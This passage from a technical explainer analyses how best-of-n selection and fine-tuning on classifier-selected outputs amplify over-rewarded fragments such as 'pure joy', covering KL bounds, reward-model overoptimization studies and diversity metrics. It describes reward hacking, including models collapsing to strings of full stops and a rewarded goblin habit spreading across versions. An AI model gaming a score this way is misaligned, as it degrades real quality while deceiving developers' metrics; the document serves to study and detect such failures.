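The fragment's spread across prompts also matters. If "pure joy" appears in 5% of outputs for one prompt in ten and never for the others, its overall share is still 0.5%. But with n = 100, the selected output contains it for only about 10% of prompts, instead of the 39% expected from an even spread, because best-of-n takes only one output per prompt. This limit doesn't apply when a single threshold selects from all outputs together. Real fragments can be very unevenly spread. For example, OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses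 but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Researchers often describe the strength of a selection by the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the starting model, the same quantity that a KL penalty limits in reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

where the logarithm is natural and the unit is called a nat. It follows from how much each output gains. An output that scores higher than a fraction u of the starting model's outputs becomes about n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be the one returned. At the very top, u is 1 and the factor is n. If every selected output had gained that much, the divergence would be log n. Most winners are slightly below the top and have gained less, which takes off (n − 1)/n, an amount just under 1. The bound is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100.

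Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, which is usually the case for whole paragraphs but often not for answers of one or two tokens.

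A small divergence does not rule out a large change in one phrase. If a phrase's share goes from p to q and everything else stays in proportion, the divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising "pure joy" from 0.5% to 19% of reviews requires a KL divergence of only about 0.5 nats, while putting it in every review requires 5.3. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores.

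### Why short fragments have the advantage

Selection can only multiply what the model has already written, and short fragments turn up by chance far more often than long patterns. If each token of a pattern has a one-in-ten chance of following the previous ones, a two-token fragment appears at a given place once in a hundred times, and a six-token pattern once in a million. A much higher pass rate cannot easily make up for this. A pattern found in one output per million, with a/b = 1,000, reaches only 0.1% of the selected set, while "pure joy" reaches 19% with a/b = 47.5. These numbers are invented, but Kwa and colleagues measured a real case. They searched directly for token sequences with high scores from a reward model, and the best one had a probability of about 10^−582 under a Llama chat model, too low for it to appear in any realistic number of samples.

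Common fragments may have a second advantage. Christian and colleagues found that many reward models give frequent words higher scores, though the evidence was uneven.

Short fragments also fit more contexts. "Pure joy" can go into a review of a musical, a cartoon or a bad thriller, while a sentence praising the lead actor's Scottish accent suits very few films. A fragment that fits many contexts starts with a higher share and can be selected on many prompts. This is also an inference. It agrees with what Pang and colleagues saw in translation, where an ellipsis and the phrase "in accordance with" spread, but they used reinforcement learning and did not compare fragments of different lengths.

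A very short output has little other text to offset the fragment. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score one-token answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. In all ten, most answers scored low and a few scored far higher. In the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored about seven standard deviations above the average token. "Love" is a sensible answer, so this shows that the score is very sensitive to a single token, but not that the score is wrong. They did not test whether the same word would matter less in a long answer.

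*ALEE* (2026) tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The test changes the meaning of one sentence and checks whether the model detects the change. Performance was 15.4% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one dataset and 16.0% lower in another, although only one sentence had changed in each case. This evidence is indirect because embedding models are not classifiers, but a classifier that also represents a whole text as one list of numbers could plausibly miss a fragment in a long text in the same way.

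Longer outputs may weaken a fragment's effect on the score, but they give it more chances to appear. A fragment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing at any given position will be in about 0.2% of 20-token outputs and 2% of 200-token outputs.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The standard measurements of how stronger selection affects quality come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then selected outputs with the small models and scored the selected outputs with the large one.

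The true score rose at first and then fell as n grew, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the true gain followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues guessed this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The number of samples grows exponentially with the divergence, so reaching the second point takes far more samples. If quality peaked at 2 nats, with n around 19, the whole gain would be lost at 8 nats, with n around 8,100.

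Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before quality fell. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues note that random errors alone would make the true score rise more slowly than the measured one, but would never make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to selected outputs that are unlike those the reward model learned from. A trigger fragment could produce the same curve, as the table of thresholds shows, but Gao and colleagues did not look for particular words. They also warn that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget, and a rise in the frequency of one short phrase is such a change.

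Their reinforcement-learning experiments showed a similar rise and fall, but it followed a different formula, d(α − β log d), and took much more divergence for the same gain. The best-of-n results are more direct evidence about selection, though no model was fine-tuned on the selected outputs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 8,192 outputs per prompt to measure the benefit of more training data. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but √(log M) was clearly better for the larger ones. Either way the returns diminish quickly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by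 only 40%. Their theory gives two upper limits on the gain, one rising with the KL divergence and the other with the amount of data. Once the data limit is the lower one, choosing from more samples cannot help and may do harm.

Both studies used a larger reward model as the ground truth, so they could not detect flaws it shared with the smaller ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this by using problems with known answers, so wording alone could not make a wrong answer count as correct. They sampled up to 512 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to select one. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Scoring unusual outputs more pessimistically prevented much of the loss. Yu and colleagues did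 not identify which features of the wrong answers led to their selection.

### False acceptances in film reviews

An experiment with film reviews is closer to the "pure joy" example. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model to complete positive reviews, then gave it the openings of negative ones. For ground truth, they counted a completed review as acceptable if an existing sentiment classifier gave "positive" a probability above one half. They simulated a human labeller who saw two completions and could choose either one or reject both. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices, and its score is above zero when it predicts that a review is acceptable.

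With one sample per prompt, the reward model accepted 104 reviews that were not positive. With the best of 32, it accepted 210 such reviews, even though the average true score had risen. At n = 32, the reward model accepted 54% of the winning reviews that should have failed. The counts for n = 32 add up to 2,000 reviews, but Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts, so comparing the counts with each other is safer than converting them to a rate per prompt.

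Rho and Lee attribute the increase to hard prompts, for which the model rarely writes an acceptable review. If none of the n samples is acceptable, and the reward model has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that the selected sample is a false acceptance is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 2% for one sample and 48% for 32. The formula is the same best-of-n formula as before, applied to any misjudged output rather than only to outputs containing a fragment.

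A stricter threshold did help in this experiment. Rho and Lee drew the samples in two batches of 16, raised the acceptance threshold as the number of samples grew, and cut false acceptances from 210 to 63. The average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466, but the number of acceptable reviews that the reward model rejected rose from 74 to 548. The higher threshold removed 70% of the false acceptances and only about a third of the correct ones, so most of the false acceptances must have had middling scores. A bad review would still have been accepted if it contained a trigger fragment strong enough to give it a top score. Some of the remaining 63 may be such reviews, but Rho and Lee did not examine their wording. The sentiment classifier that defined the true scores could also have had trigger fragments, which can't be detected from the counts.

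### When selection is harmless

If a/b is close to 1, selection hardly changes a fragment's share. With pass rates of 2.2% and 2%, "pure joy" would go from 0.5% of reviews to 0.55%. A high ratio can also be harmless if the fragment really indicates quality. Suppose 60% of the reviews containing "pure joy" are sincerely positive, compared with 20% of the others. A perfect classifier would then give a/b = 3, and selection would raise the phrase's share from 0.5% to 1.5% because positive reviewers use it more. In the original example the share rose to 19%, and the classifier's errors account for the difference.

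A developer can tell the two apart by having people label a sample of outputs with and without the fragment, then comparing the two groups' ratio of true positives with their ratio of pass rates. Even a perfect classifier makes the selected reviews somewhat more alike in wording, because people who liked a film tend to praise it in the same few words.

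## What distinct-n measures and what it misses

Since even a perfect classifier makes the selected outputs somewhat more alike, developers need a way to measure how alike they have become. The most common measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams in it:

distinct-n = different n-grams ÷ all n-grams

A value of 1 means no n-gram occurs twice, and lower values mean more repetition. Researchers usually report distinct-1, which counts single words, and distinct-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words.

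The measure comes from research on chatbots. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a model, trained on film subtitles, that gave safe, empty replies to almost everything. Four strings, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its responses. Penalising replies that were likely regardless of what the user had written raised distinct-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066. Li and colleagues divided the number of distinct 2-grams by the number of words, while later work mostly divides by the total number of 2-grams, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

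A higher distinct-n does not mean better text. On Twitter conversations, an older translation-based system had a distinct-2 of 0.351, compared with 0.270 for a newer method, but human judges preferred the newer method's replies.

### Three sets of four reviews

Suppose a classifier has selected four very short film reviews. Here are three possible results:

- Varied: "sharp script and warm acting", "great songs despite clumsy dialogue", "real tension from first frame", "good fun for all ages"
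- Shared opening: "pure joy and warm acting", "pure joy despite clumsy dialogue", "pure joy from first frame", "pure joy for all ages"
- Collapsed: "pure joy", four times

| Set | Different words ÷ all words | distinct-1 | Different 2-grams ÷ all 2-grams | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 20 ÷ 20 | 1.0 | 16 ÷ 16 | 1.0 |
| Shared opening | 14 ÷ 20 | 0.70 | 13 ÷ 16 | 0.81 |
| Collapsed | 2 ÷ 8 | 0.25 | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 |

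In the shared-opening set, "pure" and "joy" each occur four times, which lowers the number of different words by six. Only one 2-gram repeats, because a different word follows "joy" each time, so distinct-2 falls less than distinct-1. Distinct-3 is undefined for the collapsed set, because a two-word review contains no 3-gram.

### A check before training

Distinct-n needs only the texts, so a developer can compute it on the selected set as an early warning before any fine-tuning, when discarding the set wastes little work. The value means little unless it is compared with that of a random sample of the unselected outputs containing the same number of words. If the selected set has a clearly lower value, the classifier has favoured repeated wording, though there may be a good reason for the repetition.

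A normal distinct-n value is weaker evidence. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to give harmless replies, using reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reward model had learned from pairs of generated replies whose diversity looked normal, with a distinct-1 of 0.215 and a distinct-2 of 0.726. A competing method's pairs had almost the same values. But after reinforcement learning, the distinct-1 of the model's own replies fell from 0.229 to 0.110, and their distinct-2 fell from 0.740 to 0.425. Yang and colleagues attributed the drop to repetitive refusals.

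The pairs contained rejected replies as well as preferred ones, and the model never learned to imitate them. When a developer selects outputs and fine-tunes on them, the measured texts are the same ones the model will imitate, so the check should be more informative, though it still covers only the next round of training.

### Averaging over single outputs

It is a serious mistake to compute distinct-n for each output separately and then average the scores. The review "pure joy" has two different words out of two and one different 2-gram out of one, so it scores 1.0 for both. The collapsed set therefore averages 1.0, the same as the varied set.

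The separate calculation helps find a different fault, repetition inside one output. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a measure for this called seq-rep-n, which is 1 minus the distinct-n of a single output. It is high for a model stuck in a loop and zero for a model that writes "pure joy" and stops.

The moving-average type-token ratio can have the same weakness. It computes distinct-1 inside a fixed-length window, slides the window along the text and averages the results. If the window is shorter than an output, most windows lie within a single output and cannot detect a phrase that many outputs share. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared summaries by six language models with text by journalists, and this ratio was one of two measures that showed no difference in diversity between them.

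Distinct-n also depends on which outputs the developer pools. Suppose a model has one fixed answer for each of 1,000 prompts. A pool with one answer per prompt looks varied because the prompts are about different things, while 16 samples for a single prompt would all be identical. A phrase that appears once for every prompt shows up as repetition only when the developer pools outputs across prompts.

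### Larger sets get lower values

Distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, even when the writing stays just as varied, because every extra word adds to the total but only new words add to the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that researchers studying children's speech had found decades earlier that the ratio of different words to total words fell as a child said more.

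Distinct-1 falls as the sample grows, even if the model stays the same. For a model that draws every word at random from a list of 5,000 equally likely words, the expected distinct-1 is 0.91 for a sample of 1,000 words, 0.43 for 10,000 words and 0.05 for 100,000 words.

This can hide a collapse. Suppose the model first writes 500 outputs of 20 words each, or 10,000 words, with a distinct-1 of 0.43. After training, it writes 500 outputs of two words each. Half of these are "pure joy", and the rest are random pairs from the same list. The 1,000 words include about 478 different words, so distinct-1 has risen to 0.48 even though half the outputs are identical.

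The effect also appears in real comparisons. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a model called StableLM wrote the longest news summaries, averaging 133 words, and they appeared to be among the most repetitive on nearly every measure. Their compression ratio, which rises with repetition, was 2.72, against 2.54 for Llama-2. When all summaries of an article were cut to the length of the shortest, StableLM's ratio fell to 2.39 and Llama-2's rose to 2.96.

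The simplest correction is to compare equal amounts of text. Yang and colleagues took 10,000 words from each method and cut every reply to at most 20 words. Cutting removes any repetition towards the end of long texts, so distinct-n would miss a closing "pure joy" repeated in every review, while a stock opening would carry more weight than it does in the full text. In early trials, Yang and colleagues' training method quickly led the model to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", because this raised the reward. They removed many mentions of politeness from the prompts to discourage this.

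Developers should also be careful about which outputs they leave out. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles as training text, dropped rewritings shorter than 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100. This is reasonable for long rewritings, but if a model had collapsed, the same rule would drop every output that consisted only of "pure joy".

### The expectation-adjusted version

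Liu and colleagues proposed a correction that does not require equal amounts of text. Instead of dividing by the total number of words, they divide by the number of different words that a purely random writer would be expected to use:

EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct, N is the number of different words in the set, C is the total number of words, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If every word in the vocabulary is equally likely at each position, the chance that a given word is missing from one position is (V − 1)/V, and the chance that it is missing from all C positions is ((V − 1)/V)^C. The part in square brackets is then the chance that the word occurs at least once, and multiplying it by V gives the expected number of different words. Real writers use some words far more than others, so EAD is nearly always below 1.

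On film subtitles and several other collections, EAD stayed roughly level as the texts grew longer, while distinct-1 fell steeply. On Twitter, EAD also fell. Liu and colleagues suspect that the platform's length limit makes people pack more into short messages.

Liu and colleagues also compared EAD and distinct-1 with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. EAD's correlation with the ratings was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for distinct-1. These gains are small and come from only ten systems, and the rating instructions may have contributed to them. Liu and colleagues told the raters that new words are harder to add in a longer sentence and asked them to judge whether a sentence was diverse for its length, which is much the same allowance that EAD makes.

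With few words, the formula barely changes the score. For 20 words and a vocabulary of 30,522, the size that Liu and colleagues recommend, the expected number of different words is 19.99, so the shared-opening set still scores 0.70. With more words, the result depends on whether the vocabulary size V suits the text. The imaginary model with a 5,000-word vocabulary gets an EAD of 0.92 for 1,000 words, 0.51 for 10,000 and 0.17 for 100,000. EAD falls less than distinct-1 does, but the drop is still large.

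Liu and colleagues say that the exact vocabulary size matters little once it is above about 30,000. This holds for small samples but not for large ones. Doubling the vocabulary size lowers the score by only 8% for a 10,000-word set, but by 40% for a 100,000-word set. Taking equal numbers of words is therefore the safer correction when the developer has all the texts.

### Fragments in long outputs

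The five-word reviews make distinct-n look more sensitive than it usually is. Suppose there are k outputs of L words each, all containing "pure joy" once, and no other 2-gram repeats. Then

distinct-2 = 1 − (k − 1) ÷ (k × (L − 1))

The loss stays below 1/(L − 1) no matter how many outputs there are. This limit is 0.25 for five-word outputs but only 0.005 for 200-word outputs, even though every output contains the fragment.

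In the earlier film-review example, 475 of the 2,465 selected reviews (19%) contained "pure joy", compared with about 12 expected in a random sample of the same size. If each review is 100 words long, the selected set has about 244,000 2-grams, and the extra 463 occurrences of "pure joy" lower distinct-2 by roughly 0.002, a difference that a developer would attribute to chance. Distinct-n is therefore a poor early warning for a short fragment that recurs across paragraph-length outputs, though it works reasonably well when outputs are only a few words long.

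### The same idea in different words

Distinct-n counts paraphrases as variety. Li and colleagues gave the examples "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue", which mean the same thing but share no 2-grams, so together they have a distinct-2 of 1.0. This also makes the measure easy to exploit if developers train a model to raise it.

Outputs can become much more varied in wording while becoming much more similar in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through their stages of training and sampled 16 outputs for each prompt. On story writing, EAD, averaged over n-grams of one to five words, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final version of the reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between two stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that the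 trained models use varied vocabulary to express much the same content.

Olmo 3's developers had fine-tuned this model on other models' outputs, then trained it on preferences and by reinforcement learning. So the result does not show what a trigger fragment would do, though it is good evidence about the measures. Part of the base model's low EAD may also come from repetition within its stories, which is common in base models.

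### Other measures

Several other measures are in common use. The table gives the values for the three sets of reviews, wherever a hand calculation is possible.

| Measure | Varied | Shared opening | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-2, all outputs pooled | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| distinct-2, averaged over single outputs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of outputs with the commonest 2-gram | 25% | 100% | 100% |
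| Self-BLEU, 1-grams and 2-grams | 0 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Self-BLEU, 1-grams to 4-grams | 0 | 0 | no value |
| 2-gram entropy | 4 bits | 3.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Self-repetition of 4-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**The share of outputs containing the most common n-gram** is the most direct test for a fragment. Unlike distinct-n, it does not shrink as the outputs get longer. If every review contains "pure joy", the share is 100% even when the reviews are 200 words long. In long English texts, however, the most common 2-gram will be something like "of the", so the developer has to compare each n-gram's share before and after selection. In the film-review example, the share for "pure joy" rises from 0.5% to 19%. Yang and colleagues illustrate the collapse of another of their models with five replies, four of which begin with "I'm sorry". Those four answer messages as different as a request for Eminem's phone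 number and a remark about a flight to Atlanta. The measure works less well if the model varies the fragment, for example by alternating "pure joy" with "sheer joy" and "pure delight".

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a platform for testing text generators, introduced **Self-BLEU**. It is the average BLEU score of each output against the others, where BLEU measures how much their n-grams overlap. A higher value means less diversity. In the shared-opening set, two of the five words in each review also occur in other reviews, as does one of the four 2-grams. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of these fractions, √(0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.32.

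BLEU normally uses n-grams up to length 4, which can hide a short repeated fragment. No two of the shared-opening reviews have a 3-gram in common, and one zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the set gets the same perfect score as the varied one unless the software adds a small correction. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions other work in which self-BLEU failed to detect a generator's collapse. Self-BLEU is also slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores take 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 texts.

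The self-repetition score in the same paper has a similar weakness. For each output, it counts how many other outputs share each of its 4-grams, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. It detects long stock sentences well, but "pure joy" is too short to contain a 4-gram, so four copies of it score zero, the score for no repetition.

**N-gram entropy** measures how evenly the occurrences spread over the different n-grams:

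H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

where p(g) is the share of all occurrences that belong to n-gram g. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The varied set has 16 equally common 2-grams and an entropy of 4 bits. In the shared-opening set, "pure joy" accounts for a quarter of the occurrences, and the entropy is 3.5 bits. Entropy has an advantage over distinct-n, because it responds more strongly when the repetition is concentrated in one phrase. In two sets of the same size, one phrase that occurs 100 times lowers distinct-n exactly as much as 99 phrases that occur twice each, but it lowers entropy more than three times as much. However, entropy also depends on the amount of text, and a fragment in long outputs changes it very little.

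**The compression ratio** uses a file compressor, gzip, which saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references. The developer joins all the outputs into one file and divides its original size by its compressed size. Four short reviews are too little text for a meaningful ratio. A thousand copies of "pure joy", one to a line, take up 9,000 bytes and compress to under 100, a ratio above 90, while news articles and summaries have ratios between 2 and 3. The calculation is fast, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that the results agree closely with most n-gram measures. The ratio therefore has most of their faults, including sensitivity to length. With this formula, a high ratio means more repetition, but *SPA* treats a low ratio as the sign of repetition.

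**Embedding distance** compares meanings instead of words. The distance between two outputs is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors an embedding model gives them, and the measure averages this distance over all pairs. It is zero for the collapsed set. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, it fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also report the Vendi Score, which uses the same similarities to estimate how many different outputs a set effectively contains. For 16 stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

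Embedding distance can expose paraphrases that distinct-n counts as variety, but it detects fragments poorly because two words barely change the meaning of a long review. The distance also falls when a developer selects positive reviews as intended, because those reviews are closer to each other in meaning than the reviews in the original mixture were, whatever their wording.

Word-based and embedding-based measures both miss some kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became less varied even with training methods that were designed to preserve diversity and had appeared to work on those measures. A preliminary diagnosis attributes the loss to reward hacking of implicit signals in the preference data.

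### Why low perplexity is no sign of health

Developers often check trained models with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to some other language model. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}))

If the model scoring the text gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Fluent text is more predictable than a jumble of words, but repetitive text is more predictable than either, so a fall in perplexity can look like an improvement when the text has become more repetitive.

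Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, provide an extreme case. They started from a model that writes texts of 1,024 tokens in four steps, refining the whole text at each step. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text was about a given topic. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, and the entropy of the tokens within each text. For the topic of science, the averages over five runs were:

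| Model | Classifier score | Perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Flow-GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| FAV-B (estimates which changes raise the score) | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Shin and colleagues' method | 0.94 | 47.5 | 5.14 |

The samples that Shin and colleagues show from late in training with Flow-GRPO and FAV-B have no meaningful content, although perplexity alone would suggest that both methods made the text far more fluent. Two Flow-GRPO samples consist of 1,024 full stops each, and the FAV-B samples are almost entirely blank space. After a few hundred full stops, GPT-2 can predict the next one with near certainty, so the perplexity is low. The entropy reflects the repetition. If the logarithms are natural ones, an entropy of 5.11 corresponds to about 166 equally common tokens, and 0.33 to fewer than two.

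The results for politics followed the same pattern, with perplexity falling to just over 2 and entropy to below 0.6. The classifier scores varied widely between runs. But average entropy was so low that most of the science texts must have been little more than repetition, and the classifier still scored them well above the original model's ordinary prose on average. Shin and colleagues' own method leaves the text generator unchanged and trains a second model to choose the generator's random starting input. This kept perplexity and entropy close to their original values.

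This result came from training against a score, not from selection with fine-tuning, and the generator is unusual. But the warning about perplexity applies more widely because it follows from the formula. In Yang and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, perplexity fell from 2.41 to 2.23 while distinct-1 fell by half, so a developer watching only perplexity would have seen a slight improvement.

Entropy, which Shin and colleagues computed separately for each text, also misses repetition across outputs. It can detect a string of full stops, because the repetition is inside the text. But if a model instead wrote the same well-made review for every film, each copy would have normal perplexity and normal entropy, and only a measure that compares outputs with one another would reveal the problem.

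## What a model learns from the selected outputs

Repetition in the selected set becomes repetition in the model when the developer fine-tunes on that set. Fine-tuning maximises the average log-probability of the selected outputs. If q(y) is the share of the set that consists of output y, this average splits into two parts:

Σ q(y) log p_θ(y) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p_θ)

Training cannot change H(q), the entropy of the selected set. The KL divergence is zero when the model matches the set and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model writes each output exactly as often as it occurs in the set.

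The same holds for a single phrase. Let s be the phrase's share of the selected set and m its share of the model's outputs. The part of the average that depends on m is

s log m + (1 − s) log(1 − m)

which is highest at m = s. In the film-review example, "pure joy" appears in 0.5% of the original reviews and 19% of the selected ones, so training moves the model from 0.5% towards 19%. It has no reason to go beyond that, because a model that used the phrase in half its reviews would fit the selected set less well. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no such stopping point, and keeps making the phrase more frequent for as long as this raises the score.

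Neither formula includes the score r, since every kept review counts equally. The rejected reviews might have shown what set the accepted ones apart, but they are not in the data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) points out that this kind of training raises the score even though the model has access to neither the scoring function nor the rejected samples.

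A fragment may also be easier to learn than quality. Training on each of the 475 selected reviews with "pure joy" makes the same two words more likely, while what makes a review good differs from film to film. This is only a plausible guess, since the formulas describe where training would end, not which features the model learns first.

### "Pure joy" over several rounds

Suppose the developer samples new reviews from the fine-tuned model, selects again with the same classifier, and fine-tunes again. Assume that the model copies the phrase's share exactly each time, and that the pass rates stay at 95% with the phrase and 2% without it. Each round then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the pass rates, as in the one-round formula:

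odds after t rounds = starting odds × (a/b)^t

| Round | Sampled reviews with the phrase | Pass rate of all samples | Selected reviews with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% | 92% |
| 3 | 92% | 87% | 99.8% |

A developer who watched only the overall pass rate would see it climb from 2.5% to 87% and might conclude that the training was going well.

Weaker triggers take more rounds to spread. If reviews with the phrase pass twice as often as others, the phrase reaches half of the selected set in eight rounds, but if they pass 1.1 times as often, it takes 56. Meta's chatbot project had 15 versions. Over that many rounds, the phrase would rise from 0.5% to 99% at a ratio of 2, but to only 2% at a ratio of 1.1.

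The assumption that pass rates stay constant is the most doubtful part of the calculation. If the model copied everything about the selected reviews, and the classifier always gave the same text the same score, every new review would pass a second selection with the same threshold, and the phrase would stay at 19%. The rise to 92% happens only if the new plain reviews fail as often as the old ones did. Real training falls between these two cases. If the plain reviews improved enough for half of them to pass in the second round, the ratio would drop to 1.9 and the phrase would reach 31%.

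Other selection rules keep pushing the model toward higher scores each round, even when it copies the selected outputs perfectly. A developer can raise the threshold each round, as Gulcehre and colleagues did, or use best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring of n outputs. With perfect copying, t rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-n^t, so three rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to choosing the best of 512.

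Chance also matters when there are few samples, because a phrase that is missing from them cannot spread in that round. Training usually does not reach the best possible fit. With a low learning rate or a single pass over the data, the model moves only part of the way towards the phrase's share of the training data, and adding human-written text lowers that share.

The example also leaves out differences between prompts. If a developer draws 16 outputs per prompt and keeps all that pass, a prompt with a 90% pass rate supplies about 14 examples and one with a 5% pass rate supplies about one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this bias towards easy prompts in mathematical reasoning. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, reports a test score of 51.2 after training on every correct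 response and 67.2 after training on at most five per prompt. It attributes the lower score to overfitting on easy examples. By the same logic, a trigger fragment that suits one kind of prompt could fill the training set with that kind of prompt.

A phrase can also spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. At OpenAI, a reward that favoured mentions of goblins applied only to the "Nerdy" personality, but mentions also increased without that personality. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if the rewarded outputs become fine-tuning data. A later model trained on such outputs would pick up the habit by imitation, even though it originally came from reinforcement learning.

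### What happens in the limit

Ferbach and colleagues developed a theory of repeated selection after observing how people use image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. One public dataset contains only images that users picked this way, and a later generator may train on it.

In their model, a user looks at K outputs and picks output x_k with probability

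e^{r(x_k)} ÷ (e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_K)})

Higher scores win more often but not always. The next model trains on the picks and produces the samples for the following round. When K is very large, one round turns the current distribution p_t into

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^{r(x)} ÷ (average of e^r under p_t)

After t rounds, selection has therefore multiplied the starting distribution by e^{t × r(x)} and rescaled it. The result is the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1, and each further round to a weaker one. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives a one-round version of this result. If a developer keeps each output with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible score, the kept outputs follow exactly the optimal distribution for reinforcement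 learning with penalty α.

In this theory, the odds of a fragment can grow by the same factor each round. If "pure joy" adds a fixed amount d to a review's score and the reviews are otherwise alike, each round multiplies the phrase's odds by e^d, even though reviews without the phrase also improve. The factor of 47.5 in the film example corresponds to d ≈ 3.9.

A favored phrase spreads more slowly when the classifier chooses from fewer outputs, because one round of choosing from K outputs can make an output at most K times as likely. With K = 4, a phrase that starts in 0.5% of outputs and is always selected when it appears would reach 2%, 8%, 27%, 72% and 99% over five rounds.

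Ferbach and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution and fits the selected outputs exactly. They also assume that the score has an upper limit r* and that the starting model has some chance of producing outputs with scores arbitrarily close to it. They then prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) ÷ e^{r*}

The average score approaches its maximum, r*, and the variance of the scores shrinks to zero. If the starting model has a positive probability of producing outputs that score exactly r*, the process converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs.

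How much variety survives therefore depends on how many outputs tie for the top score. If a classifier gives thousands of different reviews its maximum score, they all remain in their original proportions, but if only reviews with "pure joy" reach the maximum, all others eventually disappear. This may take many rounds when the advantage is small. With d = 0.01, the odds take about 460 rounds to grow a hundredfold.

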